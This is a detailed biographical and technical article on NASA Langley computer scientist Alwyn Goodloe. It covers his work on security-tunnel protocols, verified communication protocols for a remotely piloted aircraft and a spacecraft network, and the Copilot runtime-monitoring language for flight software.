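# Alwyn Goodloe: from network security protocols to formal methods at NASA Langley

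## Career, training and the NASA Langley formal methods group

Alwyn E. Goodloe is a computer scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. He belongs to the formal methods group of the Safety-Critical Avionics Systems Branch and works on ways to show that the software and networks aboard aircraft and spacecraft behave as they should. His subjects include the verification of communication protocols and numerical programs, fault-tolerant computing, and algorithms for managing airspace, according to his NASA web page. He spent fourteen years in the software industry before taking up this work, and finished his doctorate, on network security, in 2008.

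### Proof, test and monitoring

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does it. A specification is a precise description of the required behaviour, usually in logic or a specialised language. In *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (2002), Butler, Carreño and colleagues stress that a proof must state every assumption and every step, and that each step must follow one of a small number of permitted rules. A machine can then check the whole argument as it would check a calculation. They compare the role of formal methods in computer design to that of computational fluid dynamics in aeronautics, where engineers calculate how a design will behave before they build it. They also concede that a complete proof, from requirements to implementation, is rare in practice.

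The Langley group applies these techniques mainly to safety-critical systems, those whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage to property or the environment. Testing alone cannot establish that such a system is reliable enough. If the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a one-hour flight, Butler and colleagues calculate that engineers would have to run the system for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to measure that rate. Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote does not solve the problem, because the reliability figures for that scheme assume that the versions fail independently. Several experiments on less reliable software rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level, and checking it for highly reliable software would take as long as testing the system itself.

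Proving, testing and monitoring are different ways to check that a drone's software keeps it inside an authorised block of airspace. A tester flies or simulates missions with particular routes and winds, and checks that the drone stays inside each time. The result holds only for those missions. A proof would cover every possible execution of the program, including flights nobody thought to try, but it would rest on assumptions about conditions such as the strongest wind and the largest position sensor error.

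A monitor is a separate program that reads the drone's position during the real flight and compares it with the specification. If the drone crosses the boundary, the monitor calls a routine that steers it into a safe state. This general technique is called runtime verification. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, list an aircraft's location within authorised airspace among the things it might check, along with engine heat and changes of autopilot mode.

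The case for monitoring is largely practical. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez write in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley* that most software is too large to prove correct and the work needs very specialised people, while tests cover only the cases that someone ran. But a monitor gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. It detects a violation only after it has occurred, which is useful only if there is still time to act. Whoever writes the drone's specification would therefore be wise to set the boundary some way inside the legal limit.

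### From computer algebra to NASA

Goodloe earned a master's degree in mathematics at George Mason University in 1992, with a thesis in computer algebra. This field uses computers to manipulate mathematical expressions exactly rather than approximate them with numbers. The earliest paper on his NASA page, written with P. Loustaunau and published the same year, is about representing graded rings, a type of algebraic structure, as a data type.

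According to his profile on Researchr, a website that serves academic conferences, Goodloe spent fourteen years in industry as a software engineer and an IT consultant to US government agencies before "going back to school" for his doctorate. The profile has no dates or employers for this period. His first papers with his doctoral supervisor date from 2002, so the fourteen years probably began in the 1980s, with his mathematics degree somewhere in the middle of them.

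Goodloe earned a second master's degree, in computer and information science, from the University of Pennsylvania in 2000 and a doctorate there in 2008. Carl Gunter supervised his doctoral research on the formal foundations of network security. Goodloe also did some work on embedded systems at the university. In the summer of 2002, he attended two European summer schools on logic and specification, in Marktoberdorf, Germany, and Turku, Finland.

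He then spent three years as a staff scientist at the National Institute of Aerospace (NIA), also in Hampton. The institute's researchers are not NASA employees, though they can easily be mistaken for them. Langley wanted a strategic partner and had no major research university nearby, so its managers envisaged an institute "outside the gates" where several universities could collaborate with the center, as the institute's later head recalls in Aerospace America's *Douglas Stanley*. In October 2002 the University of Maryland announced that NASA had chosen a non-profit corporation, formed by six universities and the foundation of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, to run it. The award included a contract worth up to $49 million over five years and a cooperative agreement worth $69 million over the same period, with options that could have brought the total to $379 million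 over twenty years. In late 2010, while Goodloe was there, SpaceNews reported that the institute had a budget of $30 million a year and about 200 people, counting students and consultants, and that Langley, a mile away, paid for most of its projects.

The Langley formal methods group and NIA shared projects and staff. In *Panel CPS for Aviation*, Muñoz (2008) lists the verification of an alerting algorithm for aircraft landing on parallel runways among NIA's past projects. Butler and colleagues had described the same work six years earlier as an in-house Langley project. César Muñoz writes in *César A. Muñoz* that he joined the Langley group in 1999 through ICASE, an earlier research institute at the center, worked for NIA from 2003 to 2009, and then moved to NASA itself, where he led the formal methods team. Others worked in the group without becoming civil servants. Moscato (2025) describes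 more than ten years as a key member of the Langley team, employed first by NIA and then by a contractor, Analytical Mechanics Associates. Goodloe and Muñoz published a NASA technical report on a communication protocol together in 2008.

Goodloe moved from the institute to NASA Langley about two years after Muñoz did. The exact date is uncertain, but Goodloe (2011), in *Call for Papers NASA Formal Methods Symposium 2012*, signed himself as a research computer engineer at NASA Langley on 21 October 2011. A report published in January 2012 still lists him at the institute, and a paper from December 2012 lists him at NASA. His own signature is the better evidence, since reports often appear well after their authors finish the work. He had therefore moved by October 2011, three years after his 2008 doctorate, so the dates fit. He has apparently stayed at Langley since. Scott and colleagues, whose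 paper went online in July 2026 with a 2025 copyright line, give NASA Langley as his affiliation.

### The Langley group

The group he joined had been working on fault-tolerant computers since the 1970s. Goodloe recounts in *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems* that late in that decade Langley had a contract with the research institute SRI International and the manufacturer Bendix to build a computer named SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), and a second contract with SRI to prove its operating system correct. SIFT had six processors, each connected to every other, and a reliability goal of 10⁻⁹, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure that is too low to confirm by testing. It arrived at Langley in 1981.

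Goodloe judged that proving the whole operating system correct was too ambitious, but the project produced results that outlasted the machine. They included a way to keep the processors' clocks in step when some of them are faulty, and an algorithm for reaching agreement despite Byzantine faults. In a Byzantine fault, different parts of a system receive or interpret the same message differently, as when a broken sensor sends different values to two processors.

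The project also divided the reliability problem in two. Engineers used a statistical model, a Markov analysis, to estimate the probability that enough of the hardware would still be working. Then they aimed to prove logically that the computer gives good answers whenever enough hardware is working. Nobody has to run the complete system for 114,000 years, because only the hardware failure rate has to be estimated, and the proof is supposed to rule out design errors. The argument is only as good as its assumptions about faults. For example, Langley later designed a fault-tolerant computer called SPIDER in-house, with joint funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its proofs guarantee recovery from ordinary transient and permanent faults, and laboratory tests support the assumptions behind them, but they do not guarantee recovery from a massive electromagnetic upset.

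SRI's tools for this kind of work eventually led to PVS, the Prototype Verification System, which became the group's main tool. PVS is an interactive theorem prover, in which a person directs the argument and the program checks it. This is slow, and fully automatic tools exist, but many of Langley's problems involve continuous mathematics, such as positions and speeds that vary smoothly, and Goodloe notes that interactive proof is often the only formal tool that works on them. Langley has built a large library of mathematics for PVS, from trigonometry and calculus to probability. Muñoz and Goodloe (2016) describe the usual cycle of work in *Software Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*. The researchers write requirements for a new air traffic concept in PVS and prove that these meet the operational needs. They then specify algorithms, prove that the algorithms satisfy the requirements,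 and produce prototype code, mainly for testing, before repeating the cycle.

The group's other long-running subject has been aircraft separation, which it has studied for about two decades, according to Goodloe and colleagues. In a talk on the group, Goodloe gave the standard as five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of that separation. NASA has been studying onboard software that detects conflicts and proposes manoeuvres, which controllers and pilots have traditionally done themselves. Goodloe thinks such automation moves the safety risk from people to machines rather than removing it. He notes that human intervention is one of the backups that have kept aircraft safe despite imperfect software.

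The proofs he describes are about pairs of aircraft. Each aircraft works out six possible manoeuvres for itself: left or right, faster or slower, up or down. The algorithm has to keep the two apart whether one or both manoeuvre, without any special communication between them or an unfair rule such as "lower aircraft number goes first". Each aircraft may change its vertical speed, ground speed or track, so there are nine combinations. Four are easy to prove and five are, in Goodloe's word, "tricky". Each proof has to cover every geometry in which two aircraft can meet.

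Repeating all this for every new algorithm would take a lot of work. The group therefore developed ACCoRD, a framework that puts the hard part of the proof into a general criterion. Designers of a new algorithm then only have to show that it satisfies the criterion. Any two algorithms that satisfy it are also coordinated with each other, so airlines would not all have to fly the same software. This seems the more important benefit for real airspace. Airlines would still have to agree on the criterion, which Goodloe says requires an international agreement.

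One success Goodloe cites is a project in which SRI and the avionics company Rockwell Collins verified part of the microcode of the AAMP5 processor. They found two genuine errors while writing the specification, which required them to state exactly what the chip should do. The proofs then uncovered two more errors that had been planted as a check. In 1996 Rockwell Collins hired a full-time specialist to bring formal methods into its product lines.

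Langley staff also helped write aviation standards. Goodloe says they played a critical role in the approval of DO-333, which supplements the main standard for airborne software and lets manufacturers substitute formal methods for some of the testing. By November 2024 the branch had taken part in more than 20 civil aviation standards and guidelines, according to Dutle (2024) in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*.

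Many of the people who did this work have since left. According to NASA's list of the group's former civil servants, Muñoz and Lee Pike, Goodloe's early partner on the Copilot monitoring system, are at Amazon Web Services. Anthony Narkawicz went to Amazon's drone delivery business, Kristin Yvonne Rozier to Iowa State University and Suzette Person to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Titolo, until recently a lead research scientist in the branch, is now at the company Code Metal.

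### The NASA Formal Methods Symposium

Goodloe's main service to the wider field has been to the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, a free annual meeting for researchers and engineers from government, universities and industry. It grew out of workshops that Langley began in August 1990, and a research group with members at six NASA centers now organises it, according to NASA's *NFM history*. The first meeting under the present name took place in 2009 at Moffett Field, California. Goodloe, then at the institute, was one of its external reviewers, according to NASA's proceedings (2009).

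Three years later, Goodloe and Person chaired the fourth symposium, according to NASA's website for the event. The Langley group organised it in Norfolk, Virginia, from 3 to 5 April 2012. Goodloe and Person also edited the proceedings, *NASA Formal Methods 4th International Symposium* (2012), which contain 36 regular papers and 10 short ones, about half of the 93 submissions. The invited speakers were Andrew Appel of Princeton, Patrick Cousot of the École Normale Supérieure and New York University, and Cesare Tinelli of the University of Iowa.

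He later served on the symposium's programme committees, which review submitted papers, for 2023 and 2024. Researchr's *Alwyn Goodloe* lists both, along with the 2022 committee of CPP, a conference on machine-checked programs and proofs, where he also chaired a session on security and distributed systems. Langley organised the symposium again in June 2025, at the College of William and Mary, under the banner "30 Years of Formal Methods at NASA". Slagel's *Call for Participation* (2025) lists Titolo, Dutle and Moscato among the organisers, but not Goodloe. His last documented committee is the 2024 one.

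## Verifying communication protocols for networks, aircraft and spacecraft

A communication protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange messages. Goodloe has worked on protocols for secure networks, a remotely piloted aircraft and spacecraft. Each time, he and his colleagues wanted to know whether parts that work correctly on their own still work correctly together.

### Tunnels inside tunnels

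A travelling employee may need several security tunnels to get a file from a company server. A security tunnel is a protected link between two network nodes that share the state needed to secure and check each other's messages. In *Reasoning about Concurrency for Security Tunnels*, Goodloe and Gunter (2007) describe a mobile computer that needs one tunnel to get onto the internet, a second to enter the company network and a third to reach the server. When such tunnels are poorly coordinated, the computer often encrypts the same data two or three times.

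Some tunnels have to run inside others. Suppose a gateway guards the company network, and the employee's computer needs a protected link both to the gateway and to the server behind it. The computer wraps each message for the server, then wraps it again for the gateway. The gateway removes the outer layer and forwards the rest to the server, which removes the inner layer. The request that sets up the server's tunnel also has to travel inside the gateway's tunnel. The computer may have to find the gateway first. In one Cisco protocol, it sends a discovery packet towards the server, and the gateway intercepts the packet and replies that it requires a tunnel.

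Early versions of IPsec, a widely used standard for tunnels, allowed this kind of nesting, but it proved difficult to manage and many implementations do not support it. A common workaround is for the gateway to let IPsec packets through, including requests for new tunnels, without checking who sent them. This breaks a rule that Goodloe and Gunter call authenticated traversal, under which the gateway must authenticate every packet before deciding whether to let it through. Tunnel requests may be less harmful than other traffic, but the gateway still admits packets of unknown origin to the network it protects.

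### How two tunnel requests can deadlock

Enforcing authenticated traversal creates a problem of its own. To set up a tunnel, one computer sends a request and the other sends a reply. Each computer also keeps a list of filters, which are rules such as "accept messages from B only if they come through this tunnel". The computer that receives a request installs its filter before it replies. This works well if only one of them makes a request. Goodloe and Gunter show what can happen if computers A and B both make one at the same time:

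1. Neither computer has any tunnels or filters. A sends a request to B, and B sends a request to A.
2. Both requests arrive.
3. A installs a filter that accepts messages from B only through the new tunnel. B installs a similar filter for messages from A.
4. Each computer replies to the other's request. The replies travel outside any tunnel, because neither tunnel is finished.
5. Both replies arrive.
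6. A's filter rejects B's reply because it did not come through the tunnel. B's filter rejects A's reply for the same reason.

Each computer needs the rejected reply to finish setting up its tunnel. Without it, neither can send a message that the other will accept, so both attempts are stuck.

The computers could detect the deadlock, tear down the half-built tunnels and try again. Goodloe and Gunter accept that this might be enough if the problem is rare and delays are tolerable, but they point out that rare cases often become common once people use a system in unexpected ways. Installing the filter just after the reply, instead of before, does not help, since the filter can still be in place when the other computer's reply arrives. Forbidding a computer to both make and answer requests might work, but computers that communicate as equals need to do both. Locks would only pass the problem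 to the program that had asked for the tunnel. Exempting all set-up messages from the filters cures the deadlock, but it gives up authenticated traversal.

Their own solution gives each attempt a session identifier. Every message and filter carries an identifier, and a filter applies only to messages from its own session. If A's attempt is session u and B's is session v, the filter that B installed for session u does not apply to A's reply in session v, so the reply gets through. One session can include several tunnels, so the identifier also groups all the tunnels that the travelling employee needs for one connection.

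### The tunnel calculus

Goodloe and Gunter express all this in a notation they call the tunnel calculus. They write a packet from a to b with content y as P(a, b, y). If this packet travels to a gateway g through a tunnel numbered ι in session u, it becomes P(a, g, S(u, ι, P(a, b, y))), where S marks the protected part. The state of the network is an unordered collection of packets, tunnels, filters and other items, each located at a node.

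Rewriting rules change this state. If the items on the left side of a rule are present, the rule replaces them with the items on its right side. For example, one rule sends a packet by moving it from one node to another. Often several rules could apply at once, and the calculus does not fix which goes first, so it covers every possible order of events, including the one that blocks A and B. The two researchers had first tried the π-calculus, an established notation for concurrent processes, but it gave them little help with the stored tables of tunnels and filters.

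They state three theorems about the calculus:

- Observational commutativity: if two consecutive steps belong to different sessions, swapping them does not change the messages that a session sends and receives.
- Noninterference: a session that completes will exchange the same messages whether it has the network to itself or shares it with another session.
- Progress: if a session can complete at all, then any unfinished run of it can still go on to completion.

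The formal version of noninterference compares only runs in which the session completes, so it does not rule out a run that gets stuck. The formal version of progress covers only a session that runs alone, and it guarantees that a way to finish exists, but not that the computers will take it. Showing that A and B can both finish requires combining these theorems with the fact that steps in different sessions do not depend on each other. Goodloe and Gunter conclude that both tunnels will be in place at the end. Their reasoning seems plausible, but the paper leaves the full proofs to a longer version. The paper also assumes that the network delivers every message, although they say that the results hold without this assumption.

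The calculus's largest omission is cryptography. It assumes that the protection provided by the wrapper S works, and it has no keys, key exchange or timestamps. An oracle, a function that answers yes or no, decides whether a computer's credentials are good enough. The theorems therefore do not apply to an attacker who steals a key or breaks the encryption. Other researchers had already studied those threats in depth. Goodloe and Gunter were more concerned with "friendly fire", in which a security measure itself causes the failure. They cite a 2006 US government report on industrial control systems. The report lists as many incidents caused by faulty security measures as by deliberate attacks.

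This research became Goodloe's dissertation, "A Foundation for Tunnel-Complex Protocols", which the Illinois Security Lab's project page *Tunnel Calculus* dates to March 2008. A tunnel complex is a group of related tunnels. Goodloe had already worked on the subject for some years. His publication list includes a 2002 technical report, "Authenticated Traversal", written with Gunter and three others. He and Gunter published another paper in November 2009, on protocols that discover gateways.

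Goodloe, Gunter and Mark-Oliver Stehr had also looked for a quicker way to find mistakes in a new protocol. Designers often build a prototype early because their requirements are still incomplete, whereas theorem proving works best once the requirements have settled. In a 2005 paper, the three researchers used Maude, a language that specifies a system as rules for rewriting its state, as a compromise. A Maude specification can be run like a prototype, but researchers can also analyse it to explore the system's possible behaviours. They applied this approach to Layer 3 Accounting, a new security protocol for wireless systems. The tunnel calculus is also a set of rewriting rules, but its theorems are about all possible runs and do not come from running Maude.

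### Commands and telemetry for a remotely piloted aircraft

At the National Institute of Aerospace, Goodloe worked on a protocol with a more immediate use. Muñoz and Goodloe designed it for AirSTAR, a Langley project that flies scale-model aircraft by remote control for research, and described it in *Design and Verification of a Distributed Communication Protocol* (2009). The institute numbered the report 2008-09 and NASA issued it in April 2009, so it appears under both years. Goodloe and Muñoz followed it with a conference paper, *Compositional Verification of a Communication Protocol for a Remotely Operated Vehicle*, in November 2009. An extended journal version appeared in 2013.

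AirSTAR has one aircraft in the air and one ground station, and its existing radio system treated all messages alike. But the pilot's commands are urgent, and the ground station should not resend a lost one because it would be out of date when it arrived. The aircraft's telemetry, its stream of measurements, can arrive late, but the engineers need all of it to analyse the flight. Muñoz and Goodloe therefore designed two protocols, one for weak delivery and one for guaranteed delivery. These resemble UDP and TCP, the standard internet protocols for the same purposes, which Muñoz and Goodloe say are considered too complex for AirSTAR.

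The weak protocol passes each message along. The guaranteed protocol numbers its messages and has a window, which limits how many the sender may have unacknowledged at once. Suppose the aircraft has sent messages 4 to 12, and the ground has received 4, 5, 9, 10 and 11. After a set time without an acknowledgement, the aircraft resends the missing messages. Once 6, 7 and 8 arrive, the ground has every message from 4 to 11 and can acknowledge them all with one message. If that acknowledgement is lost, the aircraft resends messages 4 to 11, and the ground discards the copies and acknowledges them again.

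The researchers used PVS, the Langley group's theorem prover, to prove a correctness property for each protocol. For weak delivery, every message that arrives is one the sender sent. For guaranteed delivery, the messages received so far are always the first part of the sequence sent, in order and with no gaps. Both properties hold even though the modelled radio link can lose, duplicate, reorder or corrupt messages. They are modest, however, because weak delivery's property would hold even if no command ever arrived, and neither property limits how long a message may take.

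They also proved that the guaranteed protocol eventually delivers its messages, assuming that the sender eventually gets to send all of them. This assumption already implies much of the conclusion. With a window of eight, the aircraft cannot send message 20 until it has an acknowledgement for message 12, so assuming that it eventually sends message 20 also means assuming that message 12 got through and was acknowledged. The proof shows that the sender cannot keep moving ahead while earlier messages go undelivered, but not that the protocol never gets stuck. If the radio link failed for good, or a flaw in the protocol's logic blocked the sender, the assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply. The 2009 report models a finite set of messages, and its proof leaves out the last window's worth. The conference paper avoids this exception by treating the stream as endless.

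### Dividing the proof

The two protocols use the same radio link, so a proof about either one has to allow for the other's traffic. Muñoz and Goodloe calculated that a direct proof would require more than 600 cases to cover every way the two senders and two receivers could take turns. Instead, they proved each protocol correct on its own, which took 21 cases for weak delivery and 31 for guaranteed delivery. In each case, they showed that if the property holds before a step, it also holds after it.

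To carry these results over to the combined system, they proved that erasing all the guaranteed-delivery traffic from the shared link, in any run of both protocols together, leaves a run that the weak protocol could have produced by itself. The weak protocol's property holds in every such run and concerns only that protocol's messages, so it must also hold in the combined run. The same argument applies to the guaranteed protocol when the weak protocol's traffic is erased. This resembles the noninterference theorem for tunnels, except that the protocols are kept apart by message type, which determines which protocol receives each message, instead of by session identifier. The method as they present it carries over the two correctness properties, but not the proof of eventual delivery, which they gave for the guaranteed protocol alone.

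The researchers put much of their effort into automation. They wrote proof strategies, small programs that work through the easy cases and leave the hard ones for a person. For weak delivery, one strategy proved 20 of the 21 cases in the original report, and the remaining case suggested the extra fact needed to finish the proof. The proof of guaranteed delivery needed six extra facts. Goodloe and Muñoz explain that the design changed several times, and that redoing the guaranteed-delivery proof by hand after even a simple change could take much of a day. With the strategies, most changes required only small corrections. Saving this time probably matters more than the elegance of the theorem if engineers are to use proofs while a design is still changing.

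The proof covers the design, not software aboard an aircraft. For example, the model lets message numbers grow forever, whereas a real program would eventually have to reuse them. Muñoz and Goodloe left out this reuse because it would have made the model much more complicated. PVS could generate Java code from parts of the specification, and they expected to use this prototype as a standard for comparison with a faster, hand-written version.

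### Reconfiguring a spacecraft's network

In his recent work on spacecraft, Goodloe returns to Maude and to a harder form of the same question. He and his colleagues describe this work in the slides *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*. ESA (2025) lists the talk among the keynotes at its Software Product Assurance Conference, which was held in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, from 22 to 25 September (exida, 2025).

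Computers aboard spacecraft increasingly communicate over special versions of Ethernet. Engineers fix the network's layout in advance, in configuration files at each node, because a fixed network is predictable and tolerates faults better. But a long mission may come to need a different configuration, and the network has to keep running with little downtime or human attention. Storing every configuration the mission might need would take a lot of memory and require someone to foresee them all. Controllers on Earth could upload each file by hand, but this is known to be error-prone, and leaving it to astronauts would be worse. Other NASA researchers have therefore developed a protocol that changes the configuration and is meant to withstand faults while doing so.

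The protocol gives the nodes different roles and assumes that they can fail in different ways:

| Node | Role | Assumed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ground system | Starts every command | Falls silent towards all nodes alike |
| Contact coordinator | Communicates directly with the ground and organises the distribution of messages | Arbitrary, including Byzantine faults |
| Module coordinator | Distributes messages within one region of the spacecraft; each region has one active at a time | Arbitrary, including Byzantine faults |
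| Switch | Forwards messages and can carry out protocol commands | Loses messages to some nodes but not others, or fails arbitrarily |
| End system | Accepts the protocol's commands and responds | Arbitrary, including Byzantine faults |

These assumptions are much more pessimistic than those in the earlier projects. In the AirSTAR model, the radio link is unreliable, but the computers at each end follow the protocol. Here, a faulty coordinator may send different commands to different nodes. Only the ground system is assumed never to send false commands, though it may stop sending them.

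The designers built the protocol from small steps called primitives. One replaces a coordinator, another reconfigures the switches, and others deliver new configurations to the end systems or check that a signal reached all its recipients. In most primitives, the ground sends a command to a coordinator, which broadcasts it, and the receiving nodes act on it and reply. The ground then requests an acknowledgement, and the coordinator collects the replies and sends them back. A full reconfiguration runs many primitives in sequence to distribute the new files, reconfigure the network's three parallel planes one after another, and signal the end systems to resume communication.

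The designers have informal proofs that the individual primitives are correct. They asked Goodloe's team to help find out whether the primitives could interfere with each other when combined. For example, the proof for a broadcast might assume that the same coordinator sends the command and collects the replies. If another primitive replaces the coordinator halfway through, the new coordinator may have no record of who has already replied. Both primitives would be correct on their own, just as both tunnel requests were.

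The earlier solutions may not transfer easily to the spacecraft's primitives. Two tunnel sessions, or a command stream and a telemetry stream, don't depend on each other, so the designer can separate them and prove that they stay separate. The spacecraft's primitives are supposed to affect each other, since each one works with the coordinators and switch settings left by the previous one, so the designer has to rule out the harmful effects while keeping the intended ones.

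The team is building two models with different tools. One makes it easy to rearrange the network and to let nodes fail in arbitrary ways. The other represents the network's parts in more detail but has fewer nodes and is harder to rearrange. The Maude model appears to be the more detailed one, as it includes the queues on each connection and the multiple routing tables that let a switch change configurations. Each node follows a state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, and Maude can explore the combinations of these states. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so the team has simplified the protocol to configure a single node. If Maude finds no errors, that result would apply only to the single-node case, and the team would need a further argument to extend it to a full spacecraft.

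Goodloe and colleagues said the project was in its early stages and reported no findings yet on whether the primitives interfere. They planned to try more kinds of faults and explore statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of failure from many random runs instead of checking every possible run.

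## Copilot: software that monitors aircraft in flight

Copilot is a programming language and set of tools for writing monitors. An engineer writes a specification in Copilot, and the compiler turns it into a small C program that checks the aircraft's data during the flight. Goodloe has worked on Copilot since it began.

NASA awarded the first contract in September 2008 to the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace, where Goodloe then worked. Lee Pike of Galois was the principal investigator. According to *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020), the work started with a survey of existing monitoring tools. Most did not suit avionics, could not meet strict deadlines or required extensive changes to the monitored program, so the researchers decided to build their own.

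In *Copilot*, Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012) argue for monitoring by citing aircraft software that failed despite certification. In August 2005, the autopilot of a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, abruptly changed the aircraft's pitch and speed. An accelerometer had failed earlier, and the computer had switched to a backup. When the backup failed, the computer went back to the first accelerometer, which was still broken. The software assumed that both would not fail at once. It also never reported the first failure, so nobody repaired the accelerometer.

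### Sampling and streams

Pike and colleagues require that a monitor not change the behaviour or timing of the program it checks, not make that program hard to recertify, and stay within tight limits on size, weight and power. Many earlier tools insert checks throughout the monitored program, which changes its timing. Copilot instead leaves the program's code unchanged and reads its variables at fixed intervals.

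Sampling can give wrong results, however. Suppose a variable should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. A monitor that reads it at the wrong moments may skip a value and report an error in a correct program, or read a value twice and miss a real error. Pike and colleagues argue that critical flight software runs on a fixed schedule, so the monitor and the program can share a clock. If the monitor then detects a forbidden sequence, there is a real fault in the program, the monitor or their synchronisation. The monitor can still miss an error, for example if the program falls behind schedule but the variable happens to hold the expected value each time it is sampled.

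Copilot treats each variable as a stream, an endless sequence with one value per sample. In one example, an engine's fuel injector should not be running if the temperature has risen by more than 2.3 degrees in 0.2 seconds. With a sample every 0.1 seconds, the specification compares each temperature with the one two samples earlier and checks another stream that records whether the injector is running. If the temperature has risen past the limit and the injector is running, the monitor calls a function known as a trigger. The engineers have to write this function themselves, and Pike and colleagues left open how a system should respond to a fault.

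The compiler rejects any specification that depends on future data or needs an unlimited history. The C program can therefore run in a fixed amount of memory. It also runs in constant time, so engineers can work out beforehand whether the monitor will fit into the schedule of the aircraft's software.

### Flight tests with faulty sensors

Copilot first flew in August 2010, on a radio-controlled aircraft at an airfield in Smithfield, Virginia. The researchers tested it on a pitot tube, a probe that measures air pressure so that a computer can calculate airspeed. Pitot tube failures have contributed to several airliner accidents. According to Galois' *Introducing Copilot*, the aircraft made six flights with four microprocessors on board. One read the tube and sent the value to the other three, which compared the values they received and voted. The researchers deliberately sent wrong values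 to some of them. Without disrupting the system's timing, the Copilot monitors looked for implausible jumps in pressure and checked that the votes had produced a real majority and agreed with each other. Because the aircraft had only one tube, voting could not have corrected a fault in the tube itself.

Pike and colleagues then built a more demanding test, with five tubes on the wings of a small Edge 540 aircraft. Each of the four processors, or nodes, had its own tube, and all four also read the fifth. This time the Copilot monitors did the voting. They had to tolerate a Byzantine fault, because in each of the five test flights one node sent random, differing values to the others. A round of voting had five steps:

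1. Each node reads the shared tube and its own tube.
2. It sends both readings to the other nodes and relays the readings it receives from them.
3. For each reading by another node, it now has one direct copy and two relayed copies. It takes the majority value.
4. It has four values for the shared tube, including its own. It discards the highest and lowest and averages the other two.
5. It takes the median of five values: this average and the readings from the four individual tubes.

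Suppose node 4 is faulty and node 1 measures a pressure of 90. Node 2 receives 90 directly from node 1 and again through node 3, so it can ignore a false report from node 4. If node 4 sends each of the other nodes a different reading for its own tube, they will find out when they relay those readings to one another.

The researchers also blocked some of the tubes with a cap and adhesive tape. With one or two blocked, the good nodes masked the faults and arrived at nearly the same pressure. With three blocked, they still agreed, but on a wrong value. The nodes voted by taking the median of five readings, which stays accurate with two bad readings but can be wrong with three. All four nodes also depended on a single clock, which a fully fault-tolerant system would have had to replace.

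In a second study, the team monitored MAVLink, a protocol for messages between small aircraft and ground stations. A MAVLink packet begins with a particular byte and ends with a checksum. Sometimes bytes inside a genuine packet, or spread over several, happen to form another valid packet. If the radio link drops out and reconnects at the wrong moment, the receiver could accept this "ghost packet" as a real command. A Copilot monitor found 32 ghost packets in about 660 megabytes of logs from several months of ground tests. The specification was about 300 lines long, and the compiler turned it into about 2,500 lines of C.

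### Rewriting a research tool

In their 2024 talk *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, Goodloe, Scott and Perez acknowledged the limits of this early work. It had produced good papers and flight tests, but the team had never argued to NASA's flight safety staff that a monitor reduced a known hazard. A "small army" of interns had built prototype after prototype, and although the interns were gifted, after years of this the code was "a bit of a mess".

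Flight engineers also found Copilot clumsy. Embedded C programs usually group related data into structures and arrays, but Copilot could read only separate variables. If the aircraft stored its GPS position in a structure, someone had to write C code to unpack it first. The researchers wrote a lot of custom code for each monitor, although Copilot was meant to spare engineers from writing error-prone C by hand.

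They decided to rewrite most of the framework and threw out dead code, poorly maintained packages and "cool" features that nobody had used. The existing code generators could not handle structures and arrays, so Frank Dedden wrote a new one for his master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Compiling an Haskell EDSL to C*. He later moved to the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Center. Dedden, Goodloe and Perez (2019) presented the result as *Copilot 3.0* that August. When Dedden announced the release, he listed himself and Goodloe as its maintainers and Ivan Perez, then at the National Institute of Aerospace, as the third developer.

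Copilot 2 could call automatic theorem provers to check that a specification had the properties its author intended. The team removed this feature in the rewrite because it relied on packages that no one supported any more, and they lacked the resources to maintain it themselves. The feature was back by the 2024 talk.

### Ogma and NASA's software classes

Copilot generates the monitor, but other code has to collect the aircraft's data, copy it into the variables the monitor reads, run the monitor at each step and supply the trigger functions. In 2020 engineers still wrote this code by hand for NASA's Core Flight System, a framework in which separate applications exchange messages. Goodloe and colleagues warn that a mistake in this code could make the whole mission fail.

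Perez, who now works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, created Ogma, a tool that generates the connecting code. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues used it in 2022 to link Copilot to FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in a restricted form of English. FRET translates a requirement into temporal logic, which can express that one thing happens before or after another. Ogma turns the formula into a Copilot specification, which Copilot compiles to C. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes the same process for ROS 2, a framework for robots, and notes that the user still has to write the function that responds to a violation.

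NASA engineers had meanwhile begun to ask whether Copilot could protect drone flights from unsafe actions. Its monitors would then count as critical flight software, and NASA safety officials would have to approve them. NASA classifies software by how critical it is. The monitors had to meet the requirements for Class C, which includes mission support software and software for aeronautic vehicles. Copilot itself could be in Class D, for research and technology software.

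Even Class D required big changes to a project that interns had mostly built. The team had to write plans, requirements and design documents, adopt a coding standard, and trace each code change to a recorded issue. They limited student work to exploration. Goodloe and colleagues say they could not have succeeded without a full-time development lead and a contractor for the documentation.

They also kept Copilot open source. Galois had published an early version under an open licence in 2010, but NASA's release process took almost 18 months. NASA reviewed the code for sensitive information, its lawyers checked the licence of every library, and everyone who had worked on the project had to sign a release. The effort brought in users and contributors from companies, universities and hobby projects.

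An error in the Class D compiler could put an error into any Class C monitor it generates, so the team checked the compiler's output for each monitor.

### Proving that the code matches the specification

Scott, Dodds and colleagues first described the tool that does this, CopilotVerifier, in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (2023), and an extended version of the paper followed in July 2026. Proving a compiler correct for every possible program has usually taken several people many years, so the team chose to prove one compiled monitor correct at a time. They finished the verifier in just under a year.

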